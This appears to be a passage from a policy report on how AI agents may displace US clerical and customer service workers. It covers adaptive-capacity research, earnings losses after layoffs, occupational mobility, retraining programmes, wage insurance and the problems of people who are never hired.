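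Customer service departments also need people to run their AI agents. Forrester expects lower-tier representatives to supervise teams of agents, step in when a request needs human judgement, and give feedback that improves the agents' answers. It also expects new "light technology" jobs for people who set up agents without writing much code, and more work for IT staff who connect the agents to company systems. Its forecast doesn't include a count of these jobs.

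Jobs running the AI are likely to be few compared with the losses. If one person ran the AI that replaced every twenty representatives, Forrester's figure of 1.3 million lost jobs would mean about 65,000 new ones. If one person were needed for every five, it would mean about 260,000. Many of these jobs would go to existing representatives, which would help those people stay employed but would not add to the number of representatives who remain. Some supervisory work is disappearing too. Forrester finds that contact centres already have fewer team leads and that AI is replacing jobs in coaching and scheduling.

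Technical support is unlikely to offset the loss of clerical and customer service jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of computer user support specialists to fall by 26,200 by 2035, and the number of network and computer systems administrators to fall by 13,200.

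## Whether displaced workers can reach the new jobs

Even if the economy gains one job for every clerical job it loses, the new jobs may require different skills, be in other places or pay less. Suppose the state of Illinois cuts 1,000 secretarial jobs in Springfield, while employers hire 500 home care aides in Florida and 500 software engineers in Seattle. Total employment stays the same, and average pay may rise because engineers earn so much. But to take one of the new jobs, a secretary in Springfield would have to move across the country and either accept a large pay cut or learn a new profession.

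### Which workers could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, measured what they call adaptive capacity, which is how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. Their index covers 356 occupations and about 96 percent of US workers. It gives equal weight to four factors:

- Savings: the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt. The index uses a logarithmic scale, so $10,000 is as far above $1,000 as $100,000 is above $10,000.
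- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.
- Local job density: the number of jobs of all kinds per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers are.
- Skill transferability: how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight for large and growing ones.

Manning and Aguirre convert each factor into standard deviations above or below the average, take the mean of the four, and rank the occupations. A score of 14 percent means that the average worker in an occupation has more adaptive capacity than 14 percent of US workers.

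The adjustment for growing occupations makes little difference to transferability scores. Suppose a clerk could move to two occupations of equal size. One is a 90 percent match for her skills but will shrink by 10 percent, and the other is a 50 percent match but will grow by 20 percent. Her transferability is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.2) ÷ (0.9 + 1.2) = 0.67, compared with 0.70 if neither occupation changed size. Skills that suit a secretary to other shrinking office jobs therefore raise her score almost as much as they would if those jobs were stable.

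The table compares adaptive capacity with exposure, for which Manning and Aguirre use the β score.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30% | 965,000 |
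| Web developers | 64% | 97% | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |

The most exposed quarter of occupations employs 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million in occupations in the bottom quarter. General office clerks and the two groups of secretaries in the table make up over 80 percent of those 6.1 million, which include no customer service representatives.

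The 6.1 million figure depends heavily on the 25 percent cutoff. A cutoff of 20 percent would shrink the group to 2.3 million, because general office clerks and medical secretaries would drop out, while a cutoff of 30 percent would expand it to about 7.4 million. The number of medical secretaries is also growing quickly, so some workers in the group are in less immediate danger than their scores imply.

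Women make up 86 percent of the 6.1 million workers, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a companion report for the Brookings Institution (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Mark Muro, a co-author, told CBS News that this has more to do with "what women do in the economy" than with the women themselves.

These workers' share of employment is highest in state capitals such as Springfield, Carson City and Frankfort, and in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, where governments and universities employ many clerks. But the share varies little between places, and is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine out of ten metropolitan and smaller urban areas. Large cities have the most of these workers, so a programme that helped only the worst-affected towns would miss most of them.

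The index is better at showing who could get through a spell without work than who would find a good job afterwards. Of the four factors, savings are the most strongly linked to exposure. They let people search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre find only limited evidence that searching longer leads to better pay. They also rely mostly on studies of isolated layoffs, in which a secretary could look for secretarial work at another firm nearby. If AI reduced hiring at both firms, her transferable skills would help her much less.

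### Earnings after a layoff

Every two years the US government surveys people who had held a job for at least three years and lost it because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million such workers from 2023 to 2025, of whom 66.1 percent had a job in January 2026. The bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) reports that 17.0 percent of the men and 14.3 percent of the women had left the labour force.

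Many of those who found work took a pay cut. Among people who moved from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. If the same was true of everyone who found work, about a third of all displaced workers had a job that paid at least as much as the one they lost. That share will probably rise, because some had been looking for only a few weeks. The survey also leaves out many call centre workers, because they often leave their jobs within three years.

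Economists usually measure longer-term losses by comparing displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs. In the research that Manning and Aguirre review, Kletzer and Fairlie found that young displaced men earned 18.3 percent less at first and 9.1 percent less after five years. Couch and Placzek found that older workers lost more than twice as much as younger ones. Losses can last up to 20 years for people who had been with their employer a long time.

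Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* shows that the cost of job loss falls mainly on workers who end up in lower-skill occupations. Neffke and colleagues found that people who moved to more demanding jobs caught up within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding ones never did.

### When technology has changed the occupation

Displaced workers lose more earnings when technology has changed their old occupation. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's demand for computer and software skills had grown. They compared this growth with the later earnings of workers displaced from each occupation, and estimated that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

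In their summary of the study, Braxton and Taska attribute this result to people who left the most affected occupations. These workers lacked the skills that employers had started to ask for, so they moved to lower-paying jobs that used their old skills. A displaced clerk might avoid this loss by learning new software, but that would not help if AI had removed the vacancies. Sarah Bana found that workers displaced from shrinking occupations had much less opportunity to find similar pay than workers displaced from shrinking industries. For example, a bookkeeper who loses her job at a failing steel company can keep books for a hospital, unless hospitals also need fewer bookkeepers.

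Workers seem to lose much less when an occupation shrinks slowly. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) tracks Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013. It compares people whose occupations later shrank sharply with people of the same age, sex, education, income and location whose occupations did not. Those in the shrinking occupations earned 2 to 5 percent less over the whole period, and those who had started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 percent.

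Over 28 years, a 5 percent loss amounts to about 1.4 years' pay and an 11 percent loss to about three years' pay. These losses are smaller on average than those after mass layoffs, partly because employers could let people retire and hire fewer replacements, which gave the remaining workers time to find other jobs. Sweden also spends heavily on retraining, but Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise.

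The Swedish results are reassuring only if clerical jobs disappear about as slowly as the jobs in the study. Edin and colleagues counted an occupation as declining if its US employment had fallen by at least 25 percent since the mid-1980s, a loss of only about 1 percent a year. At its latest rate of decline, US customer service employment would fall by 25 percent in about six years, and retirements could account for far fewer of the job losses.

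### Where clerical and customer service workers go

In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues used a government household survey to follow US workers who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024. They looked only at occupations highly exposed to AI and sorted them by whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected them to grow, stay stable or decline. About 10 percent of workers in the declining occupations moved to a different occupation each year.

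Of the workers who moved out of a declining occupation, 38 percent went to another declining one, about 34 percent to a stable one and about 28 percent to a growing one. Song and colleagues call this a mobility trap and say that these workers are 5.2 times more likely to move to another declining occupation than to a growing one, though the ratio of the two shares is only about 1.4. The 5.2 figure is an odds ratio, benchmarked against people leaving stable occupations and adjusted for the number of jobs in each destination. About 29 percent of movers from stable occupations reached a growing one, hardly more than the 28 percent from declining occupations, so the trap looks weaker than the 5.2 figure implies.

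The occupation a worker moves to does affect pay. Mid-career high school graduates who moved from a declining occupation to a growing one had a 43 percent chance of entering an occupation with median pay at least 5 percent higher, compared with 30 percent for those who moved to another declining occupation. These figures compare median pay between occupations, not the workers' own earnings. They also include people who moved by choice, who probably did better than people who lost their jobs.

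Customer service has often been a step towards better-paid work. *Written Testimony of Justin Heck* (2026), which draws on 130 million US job moves over ten years, reports that receptionists and cashiers often become customer service representatives, who then move into jobs such as human resources assistant or wholesale sales representative. Heck works for Opportunity@Work, which campaigns for employers to hire people without degrees.

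AI could block this route at several points. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) finds that almost half of the pathways from middle-level jobs like customer service to better-paid ones are highly exposed to AI. Customer service work could also become less useful as training. A representative who spends the day watching an AI agent gets little practice at calming angry customers or persuading people, skills that employers look for in better-paid jobs. Heck thinks this may matter more than the number of jobs lost, but he gives no measurements.

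### What the growing jobs require

The table compares some jobs that displaced workers might move into with customer service, where median pay is $44,770 a year. The pay and job figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay is for 2025, except for aides, whose pay is for 2024.

| New occupation | Difference in median pay | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 | Usual preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
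| Home health or personal care aide | −22% | +847,300 | Short training |
| Secretary or administrative assistant | +6% | −114,000 | High school diploma |
| Bookkeeping clerk | +13% | −86,000 | Some college |
| Data scientist | +169% | +95,400 | Bachelor's degree |

Of the large fields that are growing, care work is the easiest to enter. PHI (2025), a research and advocacy group for care workers, notes that O*NET places aides in the second-lowest of its five levels of preparation. The main obstacles are the low pay and the physical work. The physical work may be too much for a 60-year-old secretary after a career at a desk.

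Better-paid health care jobs often require a degree and a licence. Suppose a secretary earning $47,540 a year stops working for two years to train for a job that pays $20,000 a year more. She loses about $95,000 in wages and needs almost five years in the new job to earn it back, not counting tuition. This is a good investment if she starts training at 30, but if she starts at 58, she won't break even until about 65.

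Medical secretary is probably the easiest growing job for displaced office workers to get, since they already know how to book appointments and keep records. But it has a higher exposure score than general secretarial work, so a clerk who becomes one may have to change jobs again.

Few clerks are likely to get the jobs that AI creates directly. People who move into AI engineering and project coordination come mostly from academia, research and data analysis, according to Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes* (2026).

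### Does retraining work?

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, evaluated the main US job training programme, run under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. They compared workers in about 108,000 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 with similar workers who got only help with their job search. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, or roughly 15 percent of the trainees' earlier pay. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040.

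A newer version, with data to 2024, finds that the earnings gain from training for workers from occupations highly exposed to AI rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. On this evidence, displaced clerks would usually gain more from training for work that AI cannot easily do than from learning to work with AI.

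These gains may be overstated. People who choose training may be more determined than those who don't, and the matching cannot fully account for that. The researchers could follow earnings for only three quarters after the programme, and only 22 percent of the training records included complete occupation codes. The gains were also largest when employers were short of workers, so training might help much less if AI made jobs scarce and more people needed it.

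The programme is also small. It provided about 1.67 million periods of training over twelve years, or about 140,000 a year, less than a third of the number of office jobs lost in the year to May 2025. Only about a third of the training was in the part of the programme for people who had lost their jobs.

Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave training and longer unemployment benefits to workers displaced by international trade, reached opposite conclusions. According to The Century Foundation, which supports the programme, one found that participants earned $3,000 a year less than non-participants after four years, and a later one found that they earned $50,000 more over ten years. The later study, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018), has the better design because it used the nearly random assignment of cases to investigators. Some investigators approved more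 applications than others, so similar workers could get different decisions by luck.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. In the US version, workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs because of trade could skip training and receive up to half of the difference for up to two years. A clerk whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would get up to $5,000 a year.

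Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 workers, comparing those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. Other benefits, such as disability insurance, also become easier to get at 50, so the researchers subtracted the difference between the same two age groups among displaced workers whose employers' cases the government had rejected.

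Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four. Over the four years, they earned over $18,000 more in total, excluding the payments, while workers just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630. The programme more than paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

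Part of the early difference may arise because workers under 50 had to attend training to get the programme's longer unemployment benefits. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study using Virginia data, found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects. Wage insurance mostly got people back to work sooner, and did not lead them into growing industries or better jobs. If a large programme got hundreds of thousands of clerks back to work sooner at once, some of them would take jobs that other applicants would have got.

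A customer service representative whose job moved to Manila could in principle have qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but one replaced by an AI agent could not. The program stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022.

### People who never get hired

When employers shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, they mainly hurt the people who would have filled them, including recent school leavers, parents returning to work and cashiers hoping for better pay. Existing staff also find it harder to move to a better job when other employers have stopped hiring too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026) describes this pattern across the US economy, with people with jobs staying in them while new entrants struggle to find work.

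A young person who isn't hired probably loses less than an older worker who is laid off, because a 20-year-old has no long career to lose and can train for something else. After telephone companies automated their switchboards, the next generation of young women found other work more easily than the operators who lost their jobs. But a bad start can have lasting effects. Manning and Aguirre cite research showing that people who graduate during recessions can earn less for years, and small differences in early pay add up over a career.

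People who aren't hired because of AI are hard to help because most programmes for displaced workers are for people who have lost a job. Wage insurance needs an old wage to compare with the new one. The federal training programme's part for displaced workers requires a layoff or notice of one, and its part for young people accounts for less than 1 percent of trainees. An applicant with a low income might qualify for training through the programme for disadvantaged adults, but nobody could tell whether AI was the reason she hadn't been hired. A programme for people like her would have to choose recipients by age, education or location, so it would also pay for many who would have found work without it.
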